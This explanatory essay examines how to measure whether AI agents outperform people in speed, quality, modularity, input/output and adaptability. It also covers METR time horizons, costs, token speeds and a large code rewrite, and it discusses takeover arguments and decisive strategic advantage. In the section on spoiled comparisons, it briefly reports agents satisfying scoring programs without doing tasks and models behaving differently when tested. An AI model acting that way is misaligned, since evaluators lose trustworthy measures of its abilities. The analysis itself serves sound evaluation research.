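# Superhuman AI agents: judging their speed, quality, modularity, input and output, and adaptability, and what these mean for power and control

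## What is claimed, and where the claim comes from

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps, using tools and acting on what it observes. A chatbot that answers a single question is barely an agent. A coding agent asked to fix a bug opens the files, runs the tests, then edits the code and reruns the tests until they pass or its budget runs out. Most current agents are built around a language model, which is a neural network trained on very large amounts of text. Many copies of the same model can run at the same time.

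For decades, some researchers and philosophers have argued that artificial agents could surpass the best human minds in several ways at once, and that people might then lose influence over the agents or over each other. Most of what they have had in mind falls under five headings: speed, quality, modularity, input and output, and adaptability. An agent is superhuman at a task if it does better than the best people under a stated limit of time and money. The limit matters because a person with ten years and a large staff can do much that the same person can't do in a few days.

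### The five advantages

Speed is how quickly an agent thinks and finishes work, measured in clock time. An agent can read a forty-page lease and flag the odd clauses in a minute or two, a job that would take a solicitor an afternoon.

Quality is how good the thinking is, apart from how fast it is or how much of it there is. A club chess player with a week to spend on one move will still miss things that a grandmaster sees in minutes. *Superintelligence 5*, a post for an online reading group, illustrates the distinction with a better baker, who might bake a cake faster (speed), bake more cakes (quantity), or bake better cakes (quality).

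More cakes are a matter of modularity, which here means that an agent consists of parts that its operators can copy, enlarge, swap and recombine. A restaurant with a brilliant chef and a full house on Saturday night cannot run off nine more of the chef. Whoever operates an AI agent, and has the hardware, can start nine more copies, give each a larger memory, replace the model inside with a newer one, or set one copy to check the work of the rest. (Psychologists use the word more narrowly, for a part of the mind that specialises in one kind of information, such as faces.)

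Input and output is how much information an agent can take in and send out, and through how many channels at once. A night guard in front of forty camera screens watches only one or two of them, while software can process all forty. This trait is hard to separate from modularity, because a thousand simultaneous phone calls could be handled by one agent or split among a thousand copies.

Adaptability is how quickly, and with how few resources, an agent or a group of its copies learns to do something new. A new payroll clerk takes weeks to learn a firm's peculiar system, and so does the clerk's successor. If one copy of an agent works out the system and leaves good notes where the other copies can read them, the others start from those notes.

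### Capability, power and control

People who argue about superhuman AI often conflate capability, power, and control. Capability is what an agent can do. Power is what it can bring about despite resistance from rivals, the law, or people who would prefer something else. Control is people's ability to correct or stop the agent.

Superhuman ability, power, and freedom from human control don't necessarily go together. A chess engine can beat every human player but has no power over anyone. A computer worm is far simpler than the programmer who wrote it, but the programmer can't recall it once it has spread. A central bank has enormous power, but a legislature can rewrite its mandate.

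Sotala (2012), in *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds*, distinguishes intelligence from "optimization power". Intelligence, in the definition Sotala adopts, measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Optimization power is the agent's general ability to achieve its own goals, which also depends on allies, resources and the means of getting more of both. A prisoner may therefore have less optimization power than a less intelligent general. Sotala examines how digital minds might accumulate optimization power. On this view, the danger comes from minds that have more of it than humanity does and have different goals.

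The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a similar distinction but draw the opposite conclusion. In a passage that Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes, they divide "intelligence" into capability and power to rebut the idea that "superintelligent" AI would make human labour superfluous. They expect control to stay mainly with people and organisations, and a growing share of human jobs to consist of controlling AI. Kapoor made the same argument on a Carnegie Endowment podcast, saying that even a capable system needs human and institutional choices before it can wield power. Sotala and Kapoor could agree on every measurement of capability and still disagree about whether a capable system needs those choices to gain power, which is a good reason to keep the two terms separate.

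### Where the lists come from

The worry that machines will take over is about as old as the electronic computer. In 1951, Alan Turing wrote that thinking machines would probably soon outstrip "our feeble powers" and that people should at some stage expect them to take control (Muehlhauser 2012, *AI Risk & Opportunity*).

The classic version comes from the statistician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), he imagined a machine that could "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design a better one, which could design a better one, and so on. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion" and concluded that the first such machine would be the last invention people would ever need to make. Writers who quote this conclusion tend to leave out the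 end of it. As Gizmodo points out, Good added the condition that the machine be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control", which treats control as a separate question from capability.

Good also wrote that the machines of his time were faster and more accurate than people at routine calculation, but that people had more imagination (organism.earth, *All quotes from Irving John Good's*). In the same collection, he puts the odds of an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century at better than even. That forecast failed, which is worth remembering when reading newer ones.

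Good's definition leaves open how a machine would surpass a clever person. Sotala sorted the possible advantages into four groups. Hardware advantages are greater serial speed (doing one step after another faster), more parallel power (doing more at once) and more memory. Self-improvement advantages are better algorithms, new mental modules in the psychologists' sense, and a motivational system that could be edited to prevent boredom and fatigue. Co-operative advantages are copying, perfect co-operation between copies, better communication and the transfer of skills. The last group, human handicaps, covers biases in human reasoning that a digital mind might not share. According to Sotala, most of these advantages depend on digital minds being easy to understand and modify, though copying needs only hardware to run the copies on.

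Two years later, the philosopher Nick Bostrom described three forms of superintelligence in his book *Superintelligence*. As *Superintelligence 5* summarises them, a speed superintelligence does what a person does but faster, a collective superintelligence combines many smaller intellects, and a quality superintelligence does intellectual tasks that people in practice cannot. Bostrom thought that each could eventually build the others. He also listed ten sources of advantage, five in hardware and five in software, which AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents* reproduces.

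The most recent list comes from Google DeepMind. In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) ask what might follow as AI moves from AGI, which they define as roughly the level of a median person, towards ASI, a system that outperforms large groups of human experts at virtually everything. They derive six advantages from the fact that software can be fully described, which lets an operator run the same AI on any sufficiently powerful computer, speed it up, pause it, or copy it together with everything it remembers. They chose properties that grow with computing power in ways that brains cannot match, so on their account the gap widens as computers improve. They also stress that such a system would be neither omniscient nor omnipotent.

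The table sorts the three lists under the five headings.

| | Sotala (2012) | Bostrom (2014) | Genewein and colleagues (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Serial power; freedom from boredom and fatigue | Speed of computing elements; internal communication speed; reliability and lifespan | Internal processing speed |
| Quality | Parallel power and memory; better algorithms; new mental modules; absence of human biases | Number of computing elements; storage capacity; new modules and algorithms | Working memory and memorisation |
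| Modularity | Copying; perfect co-operation | Duplicability; goal coordination | Lossless replication; substrate independence (moving between computers) |
| Input and output | Superior communication | Extra sensors; new modalities (new senses, in effect) | Input and output speed |
| Adaptability | Transfer of skills | Editability; memory sharing | High-bandwidth sharing of experience |

Some of these placements are debatable. Freedom from fatigue is listed under speed because an agent that never rests finishes sooner, but it could equally count as quality, since tired people make mistakes. Editability is also hard to place because it helps with almost everything.

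The agreement between the columns is also weaker evidence than it looks, because Sotala cites Bostrom's earlier papers, and Genewein and colleagues cite *Superintelligence*. All three reason mainly from the properties of computers, which suggests where to look for an advantage but doesn't show how large it is in a working agent.

*Where AI Provides Value* (Schneier and Sanders, 2025) gives a rival list, which starts from jobs that AI already does. Its four dimensions are speed, scale, scope and sophistication. Upscaling video is an example of speed, and choosing advertisements for every user of every website is an example of scale, which is close to modularity. Scope is breadth, as when one chatbot writes poetry and code in any style or language, perhaps worse than a specialist but across more fields than any one person could manage. Sophistication, which overlaps with quality, is the number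 of interacting factors a system can weigh, as AlphaFold2 does when it predicts the shapes of proteins.

Schneier and Sanders's four categories do not list input and output or adaptability separately, though they add that AI can generalise poorly to truly novel tasks. Their main point, which runs counter to the older lists, is that an AI system can take over work without being better at it than a person, because it is often enough to be "merely good and fast, or adequate and scalable". If they are right, AI could change who does what well before the quality of its work is superhuman.

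### The argument in numbered steps

In 2013 the philosopher John Danaher, in a post for the IEET (the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies), gave the claim behind Sotala's list a name: the "decisive advantage thesis", on which future AI could have significant and possibly decisive advantages over people. Danaher then showed what the thesis is for. It supports the second premise of a "doomsday" argument, which runs roughly as follows:

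1. If some entity is vastly more powerful than people, and its goals contradict or undermine theirs, doom for people is likely to follow.
2. Any greater-than-human AI that people create is likely to be vastly more powerful than they are.
3. Any such AI is likely to have goals that contradict or undermine theirs.
4. Therefore, if there is such an AI, doom for people is likely to follow.

Premise 2 does most of the work, and it bundles together claims that need separate evidence. Put in terms of the five advantages, it needs at least these:

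- **2a.** AI agents can surpass the best people in speed, quality, modularity, input and output, and adaptability.
- **2b.** The same agents can have these advantages together, on work that matters outside a test.
- **2c.** The combined capability turns into power, even though people start out with the computers, the money and the legal authority, and can use AI themselves.

Step 2a has to be tested by measurement, and it may hold for some of the five and fail for others. Step 2b can fail even if 2a holds for all five. Schneier and Sanders note that a given amount of computing power generally forces a trade-off between scale and sophistication, so the agent with the highest quality may need too much computing power to run as a million copies. Danaher doubted that co-operation would be perfect, and wondered whether some capacity for self-interest might be useful to any superintelligent machine.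 Competition between copies would reduce what they could achieve together. Narayanan and Kapoor disagree with the argument at step 2c.

Premise 1 tacitly assumes that nobody could correct or stop a powerful system with bad goals in time to prevent doom. Premise 3 concerns what goals an AI system would have, which measurements of speed or quality don't directly test. Even without Premise 3, agents that faithfully obey a single company or government could still shift the balance of power towards their owner. In the extreme case, the owner could gain a "decisive strategic advantage", a lead large enough to dominate all rivals.

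Danaher also connected the thesis to Good's intelligence explosion, which needs machines that are better than people at designing machines. That is a narrower requirement than being more powerful than people. "Decisive" therefore has two meanings in this debate, and an agent might have a decisive advantage in AI research but no money or allies. Danaher thought Sotala's advantages make a reasonably powerful case but are "not quite enough in themselves", because someone still has to show that they are the right kind to produce an explosion or a doomsday.

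### What agents can do in December 2026

Good, Sotala and Bostrom wrote about machines that did not exist, but there are now AI systems to measure. Genewein and colleagues list work that AI has already done, using a lot of computing power: a proof about the breakdown of the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow with an external force, the translation of a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks, and the discovery of nearly a thousand security holes in the Linux kernel, with draft repairs. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, rates tasks by how long they take people. Its latest results are in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the best models now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that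 this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. Models do less well at work that calls for judgement. When METR asked them to design new evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026). OpenAI's figures, reported in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026), show that agents there complete 46% of research tasks of two to four hours without human help but fail 75% of complex coding tasks on inference, the running of a trained model.

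Whether that record supports the argument depends first on which people and which AI system are compared, because an agent that beats one tired engineer may lose to a well-run team. That choice therefore has to come before any measuring. Step 2a then needs separate measures of speed, quality, modularity, input and output, and adaptability. Adding these together tests step 2b, and the balance of power between people, companies, states and AI systems tests step 2c. Whether people can still supervise and stop the agents comes last, because the answer depends on how large the agents' advantages are.

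## Choosing which people and which AI system to compare

An AI agent may be better at programming than students but worse than a company's best engineers. The result also depends on whether the AI system is one copy or a thousand, how much time and money each side may spend, and which programs they have to write. Anyone who wants a fair comparison has to settle all four conditions beforehand, because changing any of them can reverse the result.

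### The people

The lowest standard in common use is the median adult. Most adults can't program, so an agent that can build a plain website exceeds that standard, but nobody would call it superhuman. The best specialist is much harder to outperform, a good team is harder still, and an institution, such as a large company or a whole research field, is the hardest.

Google DeepMind's bar for superintelligence is at the far end of this scale. Genewein and colleagues write that a system should reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on a single problem for ten years, and should do it perhaps ten times faster. The experts have only the technology of 2010. Otherwise they could spend the decade building a superintelligence to solve the problem, and no system could ever pass. Genewein and colleagues also considered calling a system superintelligent once a large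 group of people could add nothing to its work. They dropped the idea, partly because it suggests that people would be obsolete, even though people would still have to turn the system's output into something they found worthwhile.

Hiring tens of thousands of experts for a decade to run this test is impractical, so real baselines are much more modest. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, to attempt the same tasks as the agents. They generally get the same instructions and tools, and like a new hire or a freelancer, they have no prior experience with the specific task. Someone who had maintained the same code for years would often be quicker. An agent that beats METR's contractors has therefore beaten good professionals on unfamiliar work, which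 puts it well above the median adult but below the best specialist on a familiar project.

### The AI system

The smallest unit to test is a single call to a model, with one question in and one answer out. An agent adds a scaffold, the software that gives the model tools and feeds the results back to it. The largest unit is a fleet of copies.

The number of tries an AI system gets can matter more than which model it uses. AlphaCode, a DeepMind system for programming contests, solved close to 0% of problems on the first try, over 15% with a thousand tries and over 30% with a million. METR quotes these figures, collected by Kapoor and colleagues, in a July 2026 note on measuring agents. Extra tries help most when a program can check which answer is right. Without such a check, common ways of picking an answer, such as a majority vote, stop benefiting from more tries after several hundred.

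It is unfair to compare one attempt by a lone programmer with a million attempts by a machine. Genewein and colleagues allow a single superintelligence to consist of millions of running copies, and they chose such a strong human side for the comparison partly to avoid having to decide where an individual ends and a group begins.

The distinction between a worker and a team is less clear on long projects. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, points out that an hour of debugging can't usefully be divided among several people, whereas a month's work splits fairly well and a project of several years nearly always has to be split. One of Cotra's colleagues at METR has proposed rating long tasks by the calendar time a large team would need. On that measure, a job that would take one engineer three years but a team two months counts as a two-month task.

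### Time and money

Suppose an agent and an engineer each try to speed up a slow program. With $100 each, the agent makes it 30% faster, while the engineer has barely read the code and makes it 5% faster. With $5,000 each, the agent reaches 40% and the engineer 60%.

One way to score the agent and the engineer is to fix the budget and compare their results. The agent wins at $100 and loses at $5,000, so a report that gives the result at only one of these budgets is misleading. The other way is to fix the result and compare what each side spends to reach it. If the engineer needs $2,000 to reach the 30% improvement, the agent reaches it for a twentieth of the price. The agent may not reach the 60% improvement at any price.

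METR writes the two measures in terms of a curve s(x), the score that a worker reaches after spending x. The first measure compares the agent's s(x) with the person's at the same x. The second picks a target score and divides the person's spending by the agent's:

relative cost = x(person) / x(agent)

In the example this is 2,000 / 100, or 20. METR's note also describes an "expenditure horizon", the largest budget at which the agent still matches or beats a person given the same amount. Here it lies between $100 and $5,000. An agent that is better at every budget has no finite expenditure horizon, but the relative cost still shows how far ahead it is, so relative cost is the more useful measure for superhuman agents.

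Both measures are harder to apply than they look. Spending should include all costs, such as the computing bill for experiments, and both sides should know their budget in advance, since a person with a week plans differently from one with a day. Reliability also complicates the score, because going from 95% to 100% success can be worth far more than going from 40% to 45%.

The pattern in the example, where agents win on a small budget and people win on a large one, is common enough that METR has named it "tortoise-hare". The best-known case is RE-Bench, a set of seven open-ended problems in AI research engineering that Wijk and colleagues at METR published in November 2024. They compared agents with 61 human experts, who made 71 eight-hour attempts. Given two hours in total, the best agents scored about four times as high as the experts. The experts were narrowly ahead at eight hours and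 scored about twice as high as the best agent at thirty-two. The thirty-two hours were spread over separate attempts, so the result better reflects several people trying independently than one person working for four days.

Those agents are now two years old. Cotra reports that by February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 could solve 14 of the 19 software engineering tasks in METR's collection that take a person more than eight hours, but only four of them reliably. In July, METR still judged that agents gain less than people do from a bigger budget on most tasks, though it said this could change. People still seem to have a lead, but only at larger budgets than before.

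### The range of tasks

A pocket calculator is superhuman if the only task is long division. In *Human ≠ AGI*, Yampolskiy (2020) considers the other extreme, where every possible problem counts equally. He argues that by this measure the AI of 2020 was already smarter than any individual, though perhaps not smarter than humanity as a whole. He argues that people look generally intelligent only because they test themselves on things people can do. For example, software can estimate a person's age and sex and whether they smoke from a photograph of the retina, which Yampolskiy counts among the abilities that no unaided human could acquire.

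That conclusion is less dramatic than it sounds, because most possible problems interest no one. Genewein and colleagues instead require superhuman ability on virtually all tasks that people care about, which rules out AlphaFold and other systems that excel in one field. But their range may be too wide for judging power. Yampolskiy also notes that an AI system can be dangerous if it is better than people in just a few strategic domains. For example, a defence ministry would worry about an agent that was superhuman at breaking into computers, even if the agent failed Google DeepMind's test because it was very bad at poetry.

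### Time horizons

METR's best-known measure combines people, agents and tasks in a single number. The time horizon is the length of task, in expert time, that an agent completes half the time. To find it, METR first estimates how long each task takes a person, usually by averaging the times of the contractors who succeeded. It then runs the agent on each task six times and fits a curve to the results. If t is the time a person needs and h is the agent's horizon, the curve has this form:

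chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

The number b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When the task length t equals the horizon h, the chance of success is one half, whatever b is. If b is 1, an agent with a forty-hour horizon has at least an 80% chance only on tasks of ten hours or less, a quarter of its horizon.

The horizon measures how long tasks take people, not how long an agent can work alone, so an agent may finish a two-hour task in much less than two hours. A thousand one-hour maths problems don't make a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could do one each.

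At the start of 2026, the longest time horizon METR had measured was about five hours, for Claude Opus 4.5. Opus 4.6 reached about twelve hours in February. METR's latest figure, reported in November, is a working week, or around forty hours, for models such as GPT-6 Astra. At Faisal's doubling time of 3.6 months, the horizon would grow roughly tenfold in a year. Cotra guessed in January that the year would end at 24 hours, then raised the guess to more than 100 in March. The November figure falls between the two guesses.

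However, equal multiples of the time horizon can represent very different increases in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that thirty-minute tasks are hardly more difficult for AI than two-minute tasks, but that difficulty climbs steadily beyond thirty minutes. An agent therefore gets from three minutes to thirty much more easily than from thirty minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold gains. A steady doubling time in task length therefore doesn't show that the agents' underlying ability grows at a steady rate.

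An agent with a one-week horizon on METR's tasks also won't necessarily have one at work, because those tasks are self-contained and most have a result that a program can check. Agents performed substantially worse when METR judged their work as a whole instead of relying on automatic checks.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares such horizons with data on how agents perform inside OpenAI and Google. Naam estimates that the best models had a METR-style horizon of 26.7 hours at 80% reliability on 1 September 2026. That is 133 times OpenAI's own figure for its internal work (about twelve minutes) and 177 times Google's (about nine minutes).

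The gap is probably real, but these ratios may exaggerate it. Naam derived his 26.7-hour figure from the models' scores on a separate index of AI capability, not from a METR measurement. The 80% standard is also severe for messy work, because no agent can meet it at any task length if more than a fifth of the tasks are impossible as set. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports a 46% success rate on research tasks of two to four hours. That rate implies a horizon of hours at a 50% standard, whereas the 80% standard gives minutes, but both are still well short of a week.

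### The cost of longer tasks

METR lets each agent keep spending until its success rate stops rising, so the headline time horizon shows what is possible at almost any price. In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (December 2025), the philosopher Toby Ord compares this to Formula 1, which shows what cars can do rather than what is practical on the road. He asks what an agent costs per hour of human work it replaces. If an agent spends $26 on a task that takes a person two hours, its hourly cost is $13.

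Ord read the figures off a chart that METR had published with its results for GPT-5. The human engineers cost about $120 an hour. At their cheapest, the agents ranged from 40 cents an hour (Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 3.5) to $40 (OpenAI's o3). Near their limits they cost far more. GPT-5 went from about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks to $120 on two-hour tasks, and o3 cost $350 an hour on tasks of an hour and a half. Half of the attempts at that length fail, so retrying until one works roughly doubles the cost of each finished task. Ord concluded that hourly costs were probably rising exponentially along with the horizons, and that practical use would fall further and further behind the headline trend. He called the evidence moderate. The chart covered only a few models, and the prices for OpenAI's may have been several times too high.

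A rising cost per task doesn't show that agents are becoming less competitive with people, because agents are also doing larger tasks, and an eight-hour job costs about eight times as much as a one-hour job when a person does it. Ord's hourly rate already allows for that. But he compares each model at its own limit, where a slightly longer task costs a lot more. A new model can be expensive at its limit and still be cheaper than its predecessor on every task the predecessor could do. The better test is to hold spending at, say, a tenth of what a person would cost and see whether the new model completes longer tasks than the old one. If it does, the improvement didn't come from spending more for each hour of human work.

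Some evidence supports this reply. McFadyen and colleagues (2026), whom METR quotes, found that the gains between generations of models came mainly from being able to do more tasks, and do them more reliably, rather than from doing the same tasks with less computing. Genewein and colleagues also cite estimates that the price of reaching a fixed benchmark score has fallen by a factor of between five and thirteen a year since 2023. Even at the lower rate, o3's $350 an hour would drop to $70 within a year, well below the engineer's $120. Ord's warning holds best for the newest abilities, which may be too expensive to use widely when they first appear.

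### What spoils a comparison

Weak human baselines are the most basic problem. As of a January update to its task collection, METR (2026) had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and these long tasks matter most for the newest agents. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, tested how much such weaknesses matter. If the human times are all wrong by as much as one person typically differs from another, the time horizons shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so forty hours could be 17 or 92. Counting the people who failed, whom METR leaves out of its averages, raises the horizons by 28–47%, because the tasks are harder for people than the successful attempts suggest. METR suspects an error in the opposite direction, since people who knew the code would be faster than its contractors. The doubling time is much less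 sensitive to these errors and changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. It could still change if METR's harder tasks went to stronger people, a possibility that remains untested.

A test is saturated when the best systems solve nearly all of it, so their scores no longer show which is better. METR's estimate of a twelve-hour horizon for Opus 4.6 had a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, too wide to show whether the agent could manage a day's work or a week's. Small statistical choices also start to matter. In March, METR (2026) corrected a mistake in its model, which lowered the horizons of recent agents by up to 20% but affected older ones less. METR warned that its results above sixteen hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had, and in November it added much longer ones. The title of that update, by Kinniment and colleagues, still describes AI capabilities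 as "getting harder to measure".

Poor set-up can make an agent's score too low. A model with the wrong tools, or too few tokens (the units of text it reads and writes), may fail at work it could do. METR tries out scaffolds on a small practice set before the real test, and afterwards checks whether the agent had enough tokens. Even so, Ord noticed that several curves on METR's chart jumped at the end, because some models gave their answer only at the last moment, and METR may have stopped GPT-5 before it had reached its limit. Scores can also be too high, because some agents find ways to satisfy the scoring program without doing the task. METR has people review suspicious runs and rescore them. Models may also behave differently when they detect that they are being tested.

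Uneven ability is the hardest problem to fix because it is a property of the agents, not a fault in the test. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and seventeen minutes, meaning it was expected to succeed on about half of tasks of that length. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work. Udinmwen reports similar unevenness inside OpenAI, with a success rate of 79% on checks of training runs and 25% on complex coding for inference. A manager who relied on the 52% average would supervise the training-run checks too closely and the inference coding far too little.

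## Measuring speed

The parts of a computer are much faster than the parts of a brain, which makes speed the simplest of the five advantages to argue for. Bostrom gives the usual figures in the extract from *Superintelligence* that AI Impacts reproduces. A neuron fires at most about 200 times a second, while a modern processor goes through about 2 billion steps a second (2 GHz), ten million times as many. Nerve fibres carry signals at up to 120 metres a second, while computer parts that communicate by light can send them at 300 million metres a second, 2.5 million times as fast.

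Slow signals limit how large a brain can be. For any two parts to exchange a message and a reply within a hundredth of a second, the brain can be only about 60 centimetres across. Bostrom calculates that an electronic system could be the size of a dwarf planet and still exchange signals that quickly.

Slow neurons also limit how many steps a brain can take in a row. Anything it does in under a second uses at most about a hundred of these steps, so it has to do a great deal at the same time. That works well for recognising a face but badly for long division, where each step needs the result of the one before. Bostrom points out that many of the most useful algorithms are also sequential.

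### From neurons to tokens

The ten-million-fold ratio compares the speeds of individual parts, but a language model needs a huge number of steps to produce one token. As a rule of thumb, it does two arithmetic operations per token for each parameter (a number adjusted in training) that it uses. A model that uses 100 billion parameters does about 200 billion operations per token. A 2 GHz processor doing one operation per step would take 100 seconds to produce one token, or over two minutes for an average English word.

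AI chips cut this to about a hundredth of a second by doing vast numbers of operations at once, much as brains do. But most models still have to write tokens in order, because each token depends on the earlier ones.

A model that generates 100 tokens a second on a 2 GHz processor takes 20 million clock cycles per token. Someone talking at 150 words a minute produces about 3.3 tokens a second, and a neuron can fire about 60 times in the time each token takes. The model therefore produces tokens about 30 times as fast as the speaker, although its hardware is ten million times as fast as a neuron.

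Computer Weekly's *Advancing to the next frontier of AI* reports a 2026 conversation between Bill Dally and Jeff Dean, the chief scientists of Nvidia and Google. Dally said that moving data causes most of the delay once engineers optimise for the quickest response. Nvidia is therefore experimenting with simpler routers, which carry half as much data but would pass it on in under 50 nanoseconds. With these, Dally could imagine fairly big models running at 10,000 to 20,000 tokens a second. Dean has also discussed targets above 10,000 on the Latent Space podcast. These are goals for future hardware, and the most capable public model is about a hundred times slower.

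### Timing an agent

Three measures of an agent's speed are better than hardware speed: the delay before it responds, the tokens it writes per second, and the clock time until it has finished a task and the result has been checked.

The delay depends heavily on how long the model reasons before it answers. In a test of three models, Ganglani (2026), in *Streaming TTFT Benchmark*, got a first word from Google's Gemini 4 Argon in 0.29 seconds, not much longer than the usual pause between two people in conversation. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, reports a delay of 231.55 seconds, nearly four minutes, for Anthropic's top public model at its highest effort setting (*Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*). The firm measures the delay up to the first word of the answer, after any reasoning, so the two figures aren't directly comparable. In four minutes, Fable 5.2 can write about 18,000 words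 of reasoning.

Once it starts writing, Fable 5.2 produces 103 tokens a second. At 100 tokens a second, an agent writes 6,000 tokens a minute, or about 4,500 words, which is about 110 times as fast as a typist who manages 40 words a minute. The gap is wider for people who have to think about what they are writing, because they rarely keep up 40 words a minute. But the agent's count includes reasoning and drafts, which make up many of its words and never reach the finished text.

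Some models write much faster than Fable 5.2. Artificial Analysis' *Comparison of AI Models across Intelligence, Performance, and Price*, in a version from before GPT-6's release, lists Inception Labs' Mercury 2 at 939 tokens a second. Mercury 2 drafts many tokens at once and then refines them, instead of writing them in order. However, none of the four fastest models was among the most capable.

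The trade-off between speed and capability is starker in clock time. Fable 5.2 takes an average of 44.1 minutes per task on the firm's Intelligence Index, a collection of tests of reasoning, knowledge and agent work. It ranks first of 74 models for capability but 72nd of 73 for time per task. Anyone who assumes the best model's quality and the fastest model's speed together is therefore describing a system that doesn't yet exist.

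Tokens per second can also rank models in the wrong order, because models need different numbers of tokens for the same job:

writing time = tokens needed / tokens per second

Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) found that GPT-6 Astra matched Claude Opus 5 on coding tasks using a fifth of the tokens. Astra could therefore generate tokens at a fifth of Opus 5's speed and still finish at the same time. OpenAI has kept this advantage with its newer models. According to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), Fable 5.2 is the only non-OpenAI model that no other model beats on both score and tokens per task.

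Speed also depends partly on price. Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*, reports that Anthropic sells a fast mode that writes up to 2.5 times as fast for double the price per token. At best, this would cut a 44-minute task to about 18 minutes, but only if the agent spent all 44 minutes writing.

### Waiting

Agents also spend time waiting for programs to compile, for tests to run and for people to reply. A formula from 1967, known as Amdahl's law after the computer architect Gene Amdahl, shows how much this matters. As Sotala explains, it was meant for computers with many processors. If a fraction f of a program's work can be divided among n processors, the whole program runs faster by a factor of:

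1 / ((1 − f) + f/n)

The same formula works for an agent if f is the share of a job that the agent speeds up and n is how many times as fast it does that share. Suppose a job takes a person ten hours, of which seven are thinking and writing and three are waiting. An agent that is 110 times as fast does the seven hours in under four minutes, but it still has to wait three hours, so it finishes the whole job only about 3.3 times as fast.

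| Share of the job spent waiting | Agent 10 times as fast | Agent 110 times as fast | Infinitely fast agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.2 | 53 | 100 |
| 10% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 30% | 2.7 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

In the ten-hour example, doubling the agent's speed again would save about two minutes, while halving the waiting would save an hour and a half and make the job more than six times as fast as it is for a person. After a certain point, an operator therefore gains more from faster tools than from a faster model.

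Dean made a similar point in the conversation with Dally. Human programmers rarely worry about how long a compiler takes to start, but for an agent that works much faster than they do, the same delay takes up a large share of the total time. Dean expects toolmakers to redesign programming tools and business software so that an agent can, for example, get information directly out of a spreadsheet. If they do, today's agents will spend less time waiting and finish sooner without writing any faster.

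The formula also assumes the job stays the same size. Sotala cites a reply by the computer scientist John Gustafson, who observed in 1988 that people with more computing power tend to take on bigger problems. An agent that finishes its writing in four minutes could use the spare time to test five designs instead of one. The job would still take three hours, but the result might be better.

### Two large rewrites

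The half-million-line translation that Genewein and colleagues mention is the best-documented example of agents working quickly on a real project. The program was Bun, which developers use to run and package JavaScript software. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, wanted to move it from the programming language Zig to Rust because Rust's compiler rejects many of the memory errors that kept causing crashes. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) reports that agents translated 535,496 lines in 11 days. He works for Anthropic, which owns Bun, and used an early version of the company's Claude Fable 5 model.

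Sumner first spent about three hours working out translation rules with the model, then tried them on three of the 1,448 files. Up to 64 copies of the model then worked at the same time. One copy translated a file, two others looked for mistakes, and another corrected them. At their peak, the copies wrote about 1,300 lines a minute. Sumner's log shows about 758,000 new lines between 7 a.m. and 4 p.m. on the first day.

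None of that code worked yet. According to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, writing it took about two days and fixing the compiler errors took another 12 hours. Sumner counted about 16,000 of these errors. Most of the remaining time went into making the new version pass Bun's tests. In the first full run, 972 test files had failures, and two days later only 23 did. The Linux version passed every test a day and a half after that, and the Windows version was the last to pass. Even if the first draft had taken no time, the project would still have taken about nine of its 11 days.

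Ordinary tools caused much of the delay. Sumner had forgotten to pay for faster disk access on the rented computer, so one slow text search could freeze every copy for minutes. Some tests took more than a minute each, and the machine crashed several times. Sumner also told the copies not to run the compiler while translating, because it was too slow.

Sumner estimates that a small team of engineers would have needed a full year, which would make the agents 33 times as fast, but this figure combines several advantages. Willison (2026), in *8th July 2026*, puts the project's cost at about $165,000 at list prices, including the text that the copies read, and its total output at 690 million tokens. A single copy writing 100 tokens a second without a break would need 80 days to produce that much, so running many copies at once accounts for a factor of about seven.

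Most of the rest comes from working through nights and weekends. Eighty days without a break is about 1,900 hours, roughly what one full-time employee works in a year. Hour for hour, one copy was about as fast as the whole team, or three to five times as fast as one engineer if the team had three to five members. This estimate is rough because nobody timed a human team and the copies may not have written at exactly 100 tokens a second, but it is still far below the 110 times from the typing comparison.

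The main reason is that few of the tokens ended up in the program. The project added about a million lines of code, so each line took about 690 tokens of reasoning, drafting, reviewing and repair, although a line of code is usually only about ten tokens long.

Bun was also an unusually suitable project. The old program specified exactly what the new one had to do, and Bun's tests, which make about a million separate checks, worked on both versions. A team designing a new product has no such specification or tests, and has to spend time finding out what its customers want.

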